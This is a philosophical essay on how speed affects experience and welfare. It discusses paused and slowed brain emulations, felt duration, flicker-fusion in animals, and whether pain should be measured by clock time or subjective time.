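Suppose engineers stop Nell and her world in the middle of a headache and restart them a thousand years later. Campero and colleagues quote Derek Shiller, who asks whether the experience in such a case stretches over the whole interval or the subject feels nothing during it.

It is more plausible that Nell feels nothing during the pause, when she is only a stored record of the state her program had reached. If that were enough for a headache, a switched-off disk in a drawer could have one. She may still have beliefs and memories, as people do in dreamless sleep, but nothing is going on that could be an experience.

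Nell wouldn't notice the gap, because her program would resume from exactly the state in which it stopped. Mogensen points to a serious scientific hypothesis that ordinary human experience comes in separate frames with gaps between them. We wouldn't notice these gaps either, because we wouldn't be conscious during them. If the hypothesis is true, short pauses are already part of normal consciousness.

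In one sense, Nell's headache still lasts a thousand years, just as a concert can last three hours even though nobody plays during the interval. The headache may begin in one millennium and end in the next without hurting in between. Whether the pause makes it any worse for her is a separate question about how to measure pain.

A mind that runs in very short steps with long pauses between them is a harder case. Digital computers work in ticks, and engineers can slow one down by making it wait longer between ticks. For an emulation, slowing every process in proportion may in practice mean adding pauses. Suppose Nell's program runs one millisecond of her activity each century. Hearing a whistle presumably takes more than a millisecond of brain activity, so no single step contains the experience. Either steps spread over centuries together make up her experience of the whistle, or she hears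 nothing.

Chalmers would presumably say that the steps do make up the sound, just as they do at full speed, when the computer also waits between ticks. Someone who thinks short waits are harmless but long ones aren't has to say roughly how long is too long. If the answer is in seconds, they need a law of nature that links experience to elapsed time.

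## What makes a stretch of time longer or shorter for a mind?

If Nell stays conscious at *r* = 1/1000, a half-hour lunch in her slowed-down world takes almost three weeks by outside clocks. Whether it still feels half an hour long to her depends on what makes an experience feel long. Psychologists and philosophers have mostly approached this by asking why time seems to pass quickly or slowly for ordinary people, whose brains always run at about the same speed.

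### Judged and felt duration

In a blog post on *Featured Philosop-her*, the philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme (2015) describes having a wonderful time at a party when a friend comes over to say it's time to go. Suppose a guest in this position thinks it is about ten o'clock when it is actually midnight. The party's *judged duration* is how long she believes it has lasted, which we can infer from her guess. Its *felt duration* is how long it felt as it went on.

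The guest will probably say that the evening flew by, but she may not have felt it flying while she danced. The psychologist John Wearden and his colleagues think people often say time went quickly only because they look at a clock and find it is later than they thought. If so, the guest has worked out afterwards that the time must have gone quickly.

Experiments also distinguish how quickly time seems to pass from how long people judge something to last. Mogensen's *Welfare and Felt Duration* cites studies in which people reported how quickly time seemed to be passing and also estimated the length of a sound or produced a sound to match it. The reports were related to the estimates over longer periods, but not for sounds of up to half a minute. So a person can feel that time is dragging and still judge accurately that a tone lasted ten seconds.

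We can't use reports of time dragging to compare different kinds of minds, because those reports describe departures from what is usual for one person. A hummingbird's ordinary day presumably doesn't seem slow to the hummingbird, however it would seem to us. Mogensen therefore suggests first finding out what changes in a person's mind when time seems to slow down, and then checking whether the same thing has a different normal value in other minds. He adds that more than one kind of change might make time seem slow.

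### Thinking faster than the world

The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips explain why time seems to slow down in accidents by proposing that our thoughts speed up while everything around us keeps its usual pace. We might notice that change, whereas if time itself slowed down, our thoughts would slow down with it and presumably nobody would notice. On their view, which Mogensen calls *cognitivism*, an event feels long when an unusual amount of thinking, remembering and imagining goes on between its beginning and its end.

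The evidence comes largely from people who have been in mortal danger. One student, whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour, said that the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, although it took a few seconds. Noyes and Kletti, who collected this account, found that most of the people they interviewed remembered thinking faster than usual. Arstila believes these reports because people in such situations often manage a complicated series of actions in very little time.

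Arstila and Phillips differ about how we notice the change. Phillips seems to think we are directly aware of our thoughts racing. Arstila thinks we notice that we can shift our attention, react and start new actions more often than usual while the car is still skidding.

The student's figures are hard to take literally. If the skid lasted five seconds and felt as long as five minutes usually does, cognitivism seems to imply that the student's thoughts ran about sixty times faster than normal. A brain might speed up a little in an emergency, but surely not that much. Some of the five minutes was probably exaggeration or an effect of memory.

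Chess Stetson, Matthew Fiesta and David Eagleman tried to test whether experience really changes during a frightening event. They dropped 20 volunteers 31 metres at an amusement park in Dallas, according to Rethink Priorities' *Does critical flicker-fusion frequency track the subjective experience of time?* Each volunteer watched a display whose digits alternated slightly too fast to read under normal conditions. If their vision had sped up as they fell, they should have been able to read the digits.

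The volunteers thought their own fall lasted on average 36% longer than the falls they watched, but they got no better at reading the display. Stetson and his colleagues concluded that the fall only seemed longer afterwards. Cognitivists can accept this result, because they say thought speeds up in emergencies, not vision. The experiment counts against the idea that we see danger in slow motion, but it doesn't show whether the volunteers' thoughts were racing. The 36% is also a difference in judged duration, so it isn't direct evidence that anything felt longer. Unlike the student in the car, the volunteers also knew they were safe.

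In another experiment, by Hagura and colleagues, vision did seem to speed up. When people were about to reach for something, a flickering image seemed to last longer and flicker more slowly, and they were better at spotting letters that flashed by quickly. Perhaps time seems slow just before a quick movement for a different reason than it does in a car crash.

Cognitivism implies that Nell's lunch feels half an hour long, because her thoughts and the lunch slow down together. If she watches a real basketball game through a camera, she has only a few seconds' worth of thoughts before it ends, so it should feel extremely short.

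The theory is harder to apply to minds that think in different ways, because it needs a measure of how much thinking goes on. It isn't clear how to count thoughts, since planning a holiday could be one thought or fifty. This may not matter much when comparing two people, since they think in similar ways. Mogensen compares the problem for very different minds to asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe.

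### Counting the frames of experience

In 1864 the naturalist Karl Ernst von Baer proposed that experience is a series of separate moments, and that we measure time by how quickly they follow one another. *A Quantum Theory of Felt Duration* (Merino-Rajme, 2014) defends a modern version. A *quantum* here is a single frame of experience, containing everything that seems present at once, and has nothing to do with quantum physics. Each quantum feels one unit long. The felt length of a long event, such as a song, is the number of quanta it takes up, and that of a very short event, such as a click, is the fraction of a quantum it seems to fill.

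If a woman normally has ten quanta a second, a three-second fall takes thirty. At fifteen a second, it would take forty-five and feel 50% longer.

Our experience doesn't seem to come in pieces, or frames, so the idea that we count them is odd. Merino-Rajme thinks we form a rough impression of the number. Mogensen suggests we don't need to notice the frames at all. A faster frame rate would let us see details that usually blur together, such as a hunting fly's small changes of course, and those details might make time seem slow. In *The Fragmentation of Felt Time*, a later work on why time flies when we are absorbed in music, Merino-Rajme argues that absorbed attention breaks up our felt time, so the number of frames may not explain every case.

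In films, a wheel can seem to spin backwards because it makes just under one full turn between frames. People sometimes see the same illusion when they look directly at a spinning disc in steady light, which is some evidence that vision also works in frames.

An experiment by Michael Herzog and colleagues provides more detailed evidence. They showed people a stream of vertical lines, some of which had a small sideways offset. When an offset in one direction came within 450 milliseconds of an offset in the other, the two cancelled out and people saw neither. The researchers then used three offsets, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds. The first two cancelled out, but the second and third didn't, even though they were only 160 milliseconds apart.

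This makes sense if the brain collects information in separate batches. The first batch would start with the first offset and close after about 450 milliseconds, so it would include the second offset but not the third. If the brain instead continuously combined whatever had arrived in the last 450 milliseconds, the second and third offsets would be the most likely to combine.

Herzog and colleagues write as if there were gaps between conscious moments. Mogensen objects that their results only support sudden changes in what people experience. Experience might work like a computer screen that holds each image until the next one replaces it, without going dark in between. He also mentions a review by White, who found the wider evidence for frames unconvincing.

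Researchers also disagree about how long a frame lasts. Batches of 450 milliseconds would give us just over two frames a second, but other researchers link frames to the brain's alpha rhythm of 8 to 12 cycles a second. When Mioni and colleagues used weak electrical currents to speed this rhythm up or slow it down, people's judgments of duration changed too. If felt duration depends on the number of frames, we need to know which kind to count.

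A mind may update at several different rates. *Deciphering temporal scales of visual awareness* reports experiments in which a flickering pattern kept another image out of people's awareness. Flicker at 4 cycles a second delayed the image's appearance most, while flicker at 10 cycles a second most disrupted the search for a target's location. Flicker at 25 cycles a second interfered most with seeing separate shapes as one outline. These differences would be hard to explain if all of vision updated at a single rate, and other senses could add further rates.

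Merino-Rajme's theory has the same implication as cognitivism for Nell's lunch. If frames depend on brain processes, each of Nell's frames now lasts a thousand times as long by the clock, but the lunch still contains the same number of them.

### Do animals that see faster live through more time?

A light that flashes quickly enough looks steady. The lowest rate at which it looks steady is the *critical flicker-fusion frequency*, measured in hertz (Hz), or flashes per second. It is about 60 Hz in humans and much higher in some birds and insects. An animal that can see separate flashes where we see a steady glow might also experience more in each second. The table shows what would follow if flicker fusion were an exact guide to how much an animal experiences per second.

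| Animal | Flicker-fusion frequency | Subjective seconds per human second, if the guide were exact |
|---|---|---|
| Leatherback turtle | 15 Hz | 0.25 |
| Trout | 27 Hz | 0.45 |
| Human | 60 Hz | 1 |
| Salmon | 72 Hz | 1.2 |
| Dog | 80 Hz | 1.3 |
| Ground squirrel | 120 Hz | 2 |
| Pied flycatcher | 146 Hz | 2.4 |
| Honeybees, dragonflies and flies | 200–350 Hz | 3.3–5.8 |

On this reading, a salmon lives through more than two and a half times as much as a trout in the same hour, which is hard to believe of such similar fish. The human figure is also uncertain. *Critical flicker fusion frequency* reports that different methods give very different results, and that normal adults typically score about 35 to 40 Hz. With that figure, the flycatcher would live through about four seconds for every one of ours.

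These differences have a biological explanation. According to Trinity College Dublin's *Some animals "see the world" more quickly than others* (2026), in a comparison of 237 species, flying animals had flicker-fusion frequencies about twice as high as other animals, and predators that chase fast prey also had high frequencies. The university concludes that animals experience time at different speeds, but the comparison measured only how fast they see.

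Jason Schukraft, who wrote the Rethink Priorities assessment, suggests why animals with fast vision might also have more conscious moments per second. Fast vision uses a lot of energy, so evolution should favour it only when an animal can act on what it sees. A ground squirrel that spots a predator has to decide whether to run for its burrow and which alarm call to give. If it makes these decisions consciously, it would benefit from having more conscious moments in which to make them. The rest of its mind might therefore have evolved to match the speed of its vision.

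But fast vision could also help an animal without affecting its experience. A tsetse fly sees very fast as well, but its behaviour is probably mostly automatic. People pull their hands off a hot stove before they feel the pain. And our flicker-fusion frequency falls in dim light, but a fly's buzz doesn't sound higher to us, as it would if time had sped up for us. Schukraft replies that an animal's *highest* flicker-fusion frequency might still reflect how fast its mind works, even if the frequency at a given moment doesn't.

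Schukraft thinks there is a 71% chance that species differ in how fast they experience time. If they do, he gives a 55% chance that flicker fusion roughly tracks the difference under ideal conditions, meaning for animals that live in bright places, rely on sight and behave flexibly. The chance that both are true is then 39%. These are subjective estimates, but they seem reasonable, and perhaps a little generous given how much of the argument depends on the animals making conscious decisions.

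Later work gives another reason for caution. LSE's *New paper explores how animals experience time* (2026) introduces the idea of a "timescape", which Ishan Singhal, Jonathan Birch and Anil Seth use to describe how an animal's experience is organised in time. The Debrief's *Scientists Say ‘Timescapes’ Could Unlock the Mystery Behind Non-Human Perception of Time* lists the five things they propose to measure:

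- how an animal combines signals into a single moment
- how new information revises what it has perceived
- how long its attention stays on one thing
- how long a perception outlasts its cause
- how long a perception stays stable before it switches to another

A species can be fast on one of these measures and slow on another. An animal might combine signals quickly but keep its attention on one thing for a long time, and then no single number would describe the speed of its experience.

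### Is a fuller second a longer one?

Flicker fusion seems relevant because we imagine that an animal with faster vision has more experience packed into each second. The philosopher Geoffrey Lee thinks this idea of density is a mistake. In *Subjective Duration* (2013), he imagines two people, Quickly and Slowly. A one-second sound is for Slowly just what a two-second sound is for Quickly, and neither of them is making an error. If Lee is right, it would be a mistake to say that the sound feels longer to Slowly because Slowly takes in twice as much information per second.

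Everyday experience counts against this. When you close your eyes, the amount of information you are conscious of drops sharply, but time doesn't speed up. Hearing can separate events that are too close together for vision, but time doesn't pass more slowly for your ears than for your eyes.

Lee also discusses the *oddball effect*. If people see the same picture several times and then a different one, the new picture seems to last longer, even if it is shown for the same time. If the whole of experience had become denser and therefore longer, a sound played at the same moment should seem lower in pitch, and a flickering light should seem to flicker more slowly. Eagleman and Vani Pariyadath found neither effect. This suggests that the brain has several ways of timing things, and that one can go wrong while the others keep working.

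Lee's main objection is that density could help to *cause* a sense of duration without being what that sense consists of. The brain might use the flow of information to estimate time, much as a cook might judge how long a stew has simmered by how far a candle has burned, even though the burned wax isn't the time itself. A creature with no internal clock could take in a great deal of information and have no sense of duration, while another could have an excellent clock that ignored how much information came in.

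Phillips gives conscious mental activity a central role in how long events seem, so the objection applies to him too. Lee answers that racing thoughts would make an event feel long only if something in the mind kept track of them. This is a good objection to the claim that density is the same thing as felt duration. But how much a mind goes through is a separate question from how long it feels, and someone could reply that a creature with no clock might still live through a lot in an hour, even if it had no idea how long an hour was.

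Lee himself thinks that long experiences have no felt duration in themselves. He describes the stream of consciousness as a series of *atoms*, brief experiences that have no shorter experiences as parts. When you hear one note follow another, a single atom presents both notes and their order. He believes in atoms because the brain seems to combine signals from different times into a single representation of what has just happened. An atom can present a short event as lasting a certain time, but an hour is only a long series of atoms, and its felt duration is how long it seems when you look back on it.

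On this view, a lecture that seems long as you leave the room and short a week later has no single felt duration. If you never look back on it, it may have none. Lee accepts these strange consequences and admits they make it hard to say how much pain a long illness contains.

The theory of atoms is also controversial. Phillips (2014), in *The Temporal Structure of Experience*, defends the rival view that an experience has the same temporal structure as what it presents, so that hearing a melody involves hearing one note and then another. Builes and Impagnatiello, in *Experience and Time*, argue that our most basic experiences can't be spread out in time, because if they were, what we experience now would depend on what happens next. This argument counts against views like Phillips's, but also against Lee's, because he allows his atoms to last a short time.

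The rival view could give a different answer about Nell's lunch. If an experience must last exactly as long by the clock as it seems to last, her lunch feels almost three weeks long, even though she calls it half an hour. But if we require only that the parts of the experience keep the same order and proportions, slowing everything down doesn't change how long the lunch feels. Lee would say that the lunch seems half an hour long when she looks back, since her memory and sense of time work as before.

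### Minds with no normal speed

We can say how fast Nell is running without settling any of this, including whether her experience comes in frames, because we measure her speed against the original brain's.

A mind that engineers designed from scratch has no original whose speed we can treat as normal. Suppose a conscious program called Otto runs at a billion steps a second on one machine and a trillion on another. It runs a thousand times faster on the second machine, but nothing about Otto determines which speed is normal. Its speed factors are 1 and 1000 if we choose the first speed as normal, and 1/1000 and 1 if we choose the second.

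Counting steps doesn't give us a measure either. As Campero and colleagues point out, standard models of computation leave out how long a step takes, and so we can't use them to work out how many of Otto's steps equal a second of human life. One computer might add two numbers in a single step, while another multiplies a long list of them, and nobody has divided human thought into steps of the same kind.

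We might instead compare how long Otto and a person take to do the same things. Here are some invented results:

| Task | Person | Otto | How many times faster Otto is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a page | 2 minutes | 0.12 seconds | 1000 |
| Recognise a face | 0.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 1 |
| Plan a journey | 10 minutes | 100 minutes | 1/10 |

A faithful emulation of this person would give the same ratio in every row. Otto gives three different ratios, and an average would depend on which tasks we included.

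The theories of felt duration don't help much with Otto, whose thoughts may have no unit in common with ours. If its experience is continuous, it has no frames to count, and a flicker test might only measure its camera. Its reports don't help much either, since engineers could train it to call every second an hour without making anything in it run faster.

Animals are somewhere between Nell and Otto. Mouse and human neurons do similar jobs, so comparing their speeds makes some sense, but different measures give different answers. Tomasik quotes an observation that mammals from shrews to whales tend to have about a billion heartbeats in a lifetime. Measured in heartbeats, a mouse lives about as long as an elephant, though Tomasik doubts that heartbeats track experience.

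Some comparisons are possible even without a common yardstick. If Otto were at least a hundred times faster than a person at every mental task they shared, we could reasonably say that it lived faster, even if we couldn't say by how much.

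## Is a pain measured by clock time or by subjective time?

Suppose Nell is about to have a headache that would last ten minutes at her normal speed, with a badness of 5 for each minute. Just before it starts, engineers slow her and her virtual world to *r* = 1/10, so the headache takes 100 minutes by the clock. She winces at the same points in the same conversation and asks for the same glass of water. There are two ways to add up her pain:

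- By subjective time she has 10 minutes of it, so the total badness is 10 × 5 = 50.
- By clock time she has 100 minutes of it, so the total badness is 100 × 5 = 500.

Call these the *subjective view* and the *clock view*. They agree about ordinary people, whose speed factor is always about 1, so until now nobody has had to choose between them. They come apart as soon as a mind changes speed:

| Speed factor *r* | Clock time the headache takes | Total by subjective time | Total by clock time |
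|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | about a week | 50 | 50,000 |
| 1/10 | 100 minutes | 50 | 500 |
| 1 | 10 minutes | 50 | 50 |
| 1000 | 0.6 seconds | 50 | 0.05 |

If a pain varies, we can graph how bad it is at each moment, *E*(*t*), and measure the area under the curve. The clock total is ∫*E*(*t*) d*t*. The subjective total is ∫*E*(*t*) *r*(*t*) d*t*, where *r*(*t*) is the mind's speed at time *t*.

On the clock view, slowing down a suffering mind makes its life worse, and speeding it up relieves its suffering. Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose the opposite in their Principle of Subjective Rate of Time, which holds that when the length of an experience matters morally in itself, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts." They say they are formulating this principle, not arguing for it. The words "in itself" matter because a slow headache could also make Nell miss an appointment in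 the outside world, which both views can count as a further harm.

### The astronaut's headache

The clock view assumes that a pain has a definite length by the clock, which relativity seems to contradict. If an astronaut flies past Earth at 80% of the speed of light and has a headache for 60 minutes by the ship's clock, observers on Earth will calculate that it lasted 100 minutes. (The ratio is 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²), where *v* is the ship's speed and *c* is the speed of light, which is 1/0.6 here.) If neither figure is the true one, we can't use the clock view to determine how bad the headache was.

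Mogensen answers that we should use *proper time*, the time an ideal clock would measure if it travelled with the person in pain. Observers moving at different speeds disagree about how long the headache lasted by their own clocks, but they all agree on what the ship's clock read when the headache began and ended. Similarly, two roads between the same towns can have different lengths, and everyone can still agree on the length of each.

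In *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a draft paper defending the subjective view, Kalish distinguishes proper time from subjective time, though the two might look the same because both belong to the sufferer's own point of view. Proper time depends only on the path something takes through space and time, so a rock has one too.

The astronaut's case doesn't support the subjective view, because her headache has the same length on both views. Seen from Earth, her brain is running at 60% of its normal speed, and surely that doesn't make her headache any worse. But by the ship's clock her speed factor is still 1, so she has 60 minutes of pain on either view. If engineers run Nell at *r* = 0.6 on a desk, the desk clock isn't moving relative to her, and it shows 100 minutes for a headache that contains 60 subjective minutes. The two views therefore give different answers for Nell, and relativity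 gives no reason to prefer either.

### Why subjective time seems to be what counts

Geoffrey Lee asks you to choose between two painful sessions. Each lasts an hour by the clock, and the pain is equally intense throughout. In one, everything in your brain will run at double speed, so the hour will be just like two ordinary hours of pain. Lee thinks common sense tells you to pick the normal-speed session. Most people would probably agree, and in doing so they would be measuring pain by subjective time.

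Kalish makes the same point about a whole life, using an arcade game from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*. Imagine that someone lifts a headset off you and you remember that everything you took to be your life was a game that lasted a few minutes. Compare three versions of the game, in which you are equally happy on average:

| Game | What you live through | What you remember afterwards |
|---|---|---|
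| Fast | Decades of life, with your brain sped up | Decades |
| Ordinary | A few minutes | A few minutes |
| False memory | A few minutes | Decades |

The fast game seems to matter far more to how well your life has gone than either of the others. Memory can't explain the difference, because the false-memory game leaves you with the same memories as the fast one. The clock view can't explain it either, because it gives all three games the same total.

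The clock view is even less plausible at extreme speeds. Kalish can't accept that a second of agony is worse than half a second containing a million subjective years of the same agony, but the clock view implies that it is twice as bad.

If we measure happiness by clock time, we can make a short happy experience worth as much as we like by slowing the mind down enough. Nell is sitting in the sun, and each minute is worth 5 to her. Ten subjective minutes of this at speed *r* have a clock total of 50/*r*. At a millionth of her normal speed, the ten minutes take about 19 years and are worth 50 million. By the same calculation, a single pleasant second stretched over 81 years is worth more than 80 years of equal happiness at normal speed, even though Nell might only have time in that second to notice the warmth on her arm.

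A defender of the clock view can insist that Nell is happy for 81 years, and that we underrate this because we judge the one second by how little happens in it. That is consistent, but I doubt that anyone would give up the 80 years for the one second. The defender could also deny that so slow a mind would be conscious, but then she would have to claim that experience requires a minimum speed, and we have so far found no reason to believe that.

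### Does it matter how long a pain feels?

Mogensen thinks we trust these intuitions only because we have a hazy idea of what it is for an experience to feel long. Mere beliefs about length don't matter, since someone who is in pain for six minutes is no better off if she is convinced for the rest of her life that it was five. For felt length to matter, something about the experience itself would have to be different, and he asks what that could be.

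The answer matters even for ordinary people, because time tends to feel slower when we are in pain and faster when we are enjoying ourselves. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld claims that equally intense happiness of the same length would not make up for an episode of intense suffering. If felt duration matters and "the same length" means clock time, a simple explanation is that the suffering feels longer. Vacchablogga's *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020), a blog post defending the subjective view, points out that this would support pessimism about life in general. The subjective view would also affect how we compare animals, if some species experience time faster than others.

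Cognitivism is the theory that an event feels long when an unusual amount of thinking goes on during it. Mogensen finds it plausible as an account of felt duration, but he sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because your thoughts are moving quickly. He accepts that thinking can make pain worse in other ways. For example, someone who keeps dreading the next twinge may feel it more sharply, but then the pain is worse because it is more intense, not because the thoughts are fast.

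One could object that felt duration may matter even if a theory of it makes it sound unimportant. Pain matters, even though describing it as certain nerve cells firing makes it sound unimportant. Mogensen replies that it is controversial whether pain is nothing more than nerve cells firing. But cognitivism describes felt duration in terms of thoughts and perceptions that we already know from the inside, so we should be able to tell whether what it describes matters.

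Kalish suspects that we imagine the wrong thing when we ask whether speeding up a mind would make its pain worse. Suppose your mental processes sped up one kind at a time. At first your thoughts would seem to race. Once your perception sped up too, they would no longer seem to race, and the world around you would seem to move in slow motion. Even if we are right that racing thoughts don't make a pain worse, we may be wrong to conclude the same about a mind whose perception has also sped up.

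The other theory is that felt duration depends on how many frames an experience contains, so more frames of pain would mean more pain. Mogensen points out that a mind without frames seems possible, and we couldn't measure its pain by counting them. If we treated each unbroken stretch of its experience as one frame, eight hours of pain between two periods of unconsciousness would be no worse for it than one second.

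He then looks for another reason the number of frames might matter. A mind with more frames per second might notice brief changes that a slower one would blur together. Some philosophers think a pain twice as intense is more than twice as bad. Suppose badness is the square of intensity, and a pain switches rapidly between intensities of 2 and 8. A mind that feels every switch has an average badness of (4 + 64)/2 = 34. A mind that blurs them into a steady 5 has a badness of 25. Extra frames would then matter, but only for pains that fluctuate, and only if blurring averages the intensities.

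A more general reason would be that there are gaps between frames in which we feel nothing. If each frame of pain lasts *x* milliseconds and each gap lasts *y*, we are in pain for only *x*/(*x* + *y*) of the time. A higher frame rate could squeeze out the gaps and fill more of the time with pain. But once the gaps have gone there is nothing left to squeeze, so the pain can become worse by a factor of at most

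(*x* + *y*)/*x* = 1 + *y*/*x*

If experience comes in frames of 40 milliseconds with gaps of 10, closing the gaps could multiply the amount of experience per second by at most 1.25. For a fast digital mind to suffer a million times as much per second as we do in this way, experience would have to fill only about a millionth of our waking lives. The frames must also stay about the same length as they become more frequent. If they shrink in proportion, the total time they fill doesn't change. Mogensen notes that even if all this were true, the pain would be worse because it filled more *clock* time.

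Kalish mentions that we could avoid the limit by supposing that frames have no length. Any number of them could then fit into a second, and we would add up the pain by counting them. Kalish finds this unlikely, and it would leave us with no way to measure the pain of a mind without frames.

These are good reasons to doubt that felt duration matters in itself. But subjective time, as we use the term, is different from felt duration. When the student's car skidded, their thoughts may have raced, but nothing suggests that every process in their brain ran many times faster. When engineers run Nell at double speed, everything that produces her pain speeds up along with her thoughts, so she goes through an hour's worth of throbbing in half an hour. You could agree with Mogensen about the student and still think that Nell has had an hour of pain.

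### Simone's recorded life

In a separate argument about this kind of case, Mogensen imagines that tiny probes record all the activity in the nervous system of a woman, Simone, down to the molecules, from her birth until her death. Engineers use the recordings to simulate her life on a computer many times, at different speeds. He assumes for the sake of argument that each simulation produces a new person who has all of Simone's experiences. Some of these lives take decades and others less than an hour. If Simone lived to 80, a one-hour simulation runs about 700,000 times as fast as her original life.

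Many people think these lives are equally good, at least as far as a life's value depends on how it feels. If they are right, clock time can't be the measure. Mogensen grants this inference but denies that we have good reason to think the lives are equally good.

One apparent reason to think the copies' pains are equally bad is that the copies can't tell which of them is which. Vacchablogga relies on the principle that two experiences are equally good or bad if they feel exactly the same. But Mogensen asks what it means for two long experiences to be indistinguishable. The natural test is whether either person could know, from how things feel to her at that moment, that her experience differs from the other person's at the same point. Applying this test requires deciding which points in the two experiences count as the same.

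The two lives are easy to tell apart if we match them by the clock, because half an hour in, the fast copy of Simone is middle-aged and the slow one is a newborn. They are indistinguishable if we match them by stage of life, but that already assumes subjective time is the right way to compare them. We might try to stay neutral by calling two experiences indistinguishable if there is *some* way of matching their moments so that nobody could tell the matched moments apart.

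Mogensen answers this last proposal by imagining a very simple mind that feels a constant pain and remembers only the last few milliseconds. In one case the mind exists for one second, and in another for two. We can match each moment *t* of the shorter pain with the moment 2*t* of the longer one, and the mind could never tell matched moments apart. So the two pains are indistinguishable in the neutral sense, but the two-second pain is surely worse.

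This example comes from Lee, who compares 5 minutes of constant pain with 15. He thinks that the clock length of an experience makes no difference to what it is like, so the two pains, considered only as experiences, do not differ. He accepts this conclusion while admitting that it is paradoxical. It is easier to believe Mogensen's conclusion that more of a pain is worse even if the pain never changes.

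But a defender of the subjective view can agree that the two-second pain is worse. A steady violin note sounds the same throughout, but the string keeps vibrating, and a note held twice as long takes twice as many vibrations. A steady pain presumably also needs continuing brain activity. If the mind runs at the same speed in both cases, twice as much of that activity happens in two seconds as in one, so the longer pain also contains twice as much subjective time.

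The uniform pain is a bigger problem for the subjective view if we change the speed of the mind and keep the clock time the same. Suppose two of these simple minds are in constant pain for one second each, and one runs twice as fast as the other. The subjective view implies that the faster mind's pain is twice as bad. But it is hard to see what makes it worse, since the pain feels the same to both minds at every moment, lasts equally long by the clock, and neither mind has any thoughts about it. In an ordinary headache, the faster mind would go through more throbs and more wishes for the pain to stop, but here it only has more underlying activity, which it never notices.

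I think this is the hardest case for the subjective view. Its defenders can say that the amount of pain depends on how much activity produces it, whether or not the subject could notice a difference. But their view then loses much of its appeal, which was that it judged a life by how it is from the inside.

### The same events in half the time

The other apparent reason to think Simone's lives are equally good is that the computer performs the same computation each time. The Turing machine, the standard model of computation, doesn't specify how long each step takes, so if a mind is just a computation of this kind, its speed seems irrelevant.

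Mogensen replies that this argument mistakes a well-known weakness of the model for a discovery about minds. Experience happens in time, so a model that leaves time out is incomplete. A list of the stations on a railway line also leaves out how long the journey takes, but we can't infer from the list that the length of the journey doesn't matter to the passengers.

This is a good reply to an argument from Turing machines, but we can make the same point without them. Imagine two living brains that go through the same physical events in the same order. In one, signals travel twice as fast and the intervals between them are half as long, so everything takes half the time. It is natural to think that both people have the same pains and pleasures, in equal amounts.

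In this example, we know that one brain takes half as long as the other, so Mogensen could not object that the description leaves out how long the events take. The question is whether that difference affects how good or bad the experiences are, and someone can accept that experience happens in time and still answer no. Mogensen describes his paper as a challenge that shifts the burden of proof onto people who think felt duration matters. That seems fair, but someone who answers yes about the two brains also needs to give a reason.

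How well a life goes may depend on more than pain and pleasure. If achievements also count, two people who each write three novels have the same number of achievements, whatever speed their brains run at. On some theories it is good for people to get what they want, and the philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks desires matter more the longer we hold them. It is less obvious that he should measure how long we hold them in subjective time. If a woman's mind is slowed so much that a century feels to her like an afternoon, and she wants peace in the outside world the whole time, she has perhaps wanted it for a century.

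### Waiting between steps

If Nell feels nothing while her program is paused, a wait between steps should affect how bad her headache is no more than a dreamless sleep would. A man who has a toothache for half an hour, sleeps for eight hours and then has the toothache for another half-hour has been in pain for one hour.

Suppose each step of Nell's program takes a microsecond, and engineers slow her to *r* = 1/10 by adding a wait of nine microseconds after every step. Her headache now takes ten times as long, but the waits account for all the extra time. If she feels nothing during them, even the clock view should give the headache the same total as before. The total reaches 500 only if the engineers slow her by stretching each step.

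This would make the clock view less alarming in practice, because engineers couldn't make Nell's headache much worse, or her afternoon in the sun much better, by adding waits. But the clock view would then imply that one way of slowing her to a tenth of her speed makes the headache ten times worse, while another makes it no worse. She couldn't tell the two apart, and they would look equally slow from outside. Defenders of the clock view can accept this, since they think the stretched headache fills more time with pain.

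They would still have to decide when Nell is in pain. If a single step is too short to contain any pain, it may be impossible to divide the time into moments when she is in pain and moments when she isn't. The clock view would then need a further rule about which waits to count.

### How much of the person a pain happens to

Most defences of the subjective view appeal to cases like these. Kalish also tries to explain why subjective time should matter, by distinguishing two ways of thinking about welfare. On the *container view*, what matters is how much happiness or suffering there is in the world, and minds are just where it occurs. This leads naturally to the clock view, because a headache that lasts longer by the clock adds more suffering to the world. On the *subject view*, suffering is bad because it is bad for someone, so what matters is how much of it happens to that person. If a mind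 runs at double speed, twice as much of its life goes by in each minute, so a minute of pain happens to twice as much of the person. This gives the second of the two formulas, with *r*(*t*) as the rate at which the person's life unfolds.

When Kalish put this idea to him, Mogensen objected that it assumes a person is the stream of thoughts that speeds up or slows down. He suggested that we may be our feelings at least as much as our thoughts, and that a pain may not be something that happens to a separate stream of thinking. If so, faster thoughts don't mean there is more of the person to suffer. Kalish takes this seriously, because a machine that had thoughts but no feelings wouldn't seem to have anything at stake.

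Kalish responds by questioning how we measure feelings. If a brain processes a certain number of hormone molecules during a headache, it processes the same number when everything runs at half speed. If we took a snapshot every second and added up the molecules in all the snapshots, the total would be larger for the slower brain, because its headache would appear in more of them. But that total would not be the amount of hormone the brain had processed. According to Kalish, the clock view measures pain in the same way, by adding up how bad it is at each moment.

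This comparison is useful but doesn't settle the matter, because adding up snapshots is the right method for some purposes. A hospital can measure its work by the number of operations it performs or by the number of nights patients stay. A patient who recovers at half the usual speed has still had one operation, but she stays for twice as many nights. Pain adds up like operations on the subjective view and like nights on the clock view.

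## Does a slower mind have a lower degree of consciousness?

In the sums for Nell's headache, each minute had a badness of 5 whatever her speed. Someone who believes in degrees of consciousness might object. At *r* = 1/10, Nell does a tenth as much in each clock second, so perhaps she is only a tenth as conscious, and perhaps a pain is less bad when the person feeling it is less conscious.

This objection depends on a measure of consciousness that falls when a mind slows down, and the graded view doesn't include one. Lee argues that the right measure depends on the true theory of consciousness. Even without knowing that theory, we can work out how slowing a mind would affect some likely measures.

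### What changes at a tenth of the speed

Suppose that at normal speed Nell's program takes a million steps for each second of her life. (A real emulation would need far more.) When she notices something, the information reaches 12 of the 15 main systems in her mind and stays available for 0.3 seconds. With these invented figures, the measures come out like this:

| Possible measure of degree | *r* = 1/10 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 10 |
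|---|---|---|---|
| Integration (phi) | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Systems that receive the information | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Clock time for which it stays available | 3 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| Steps per clock second | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
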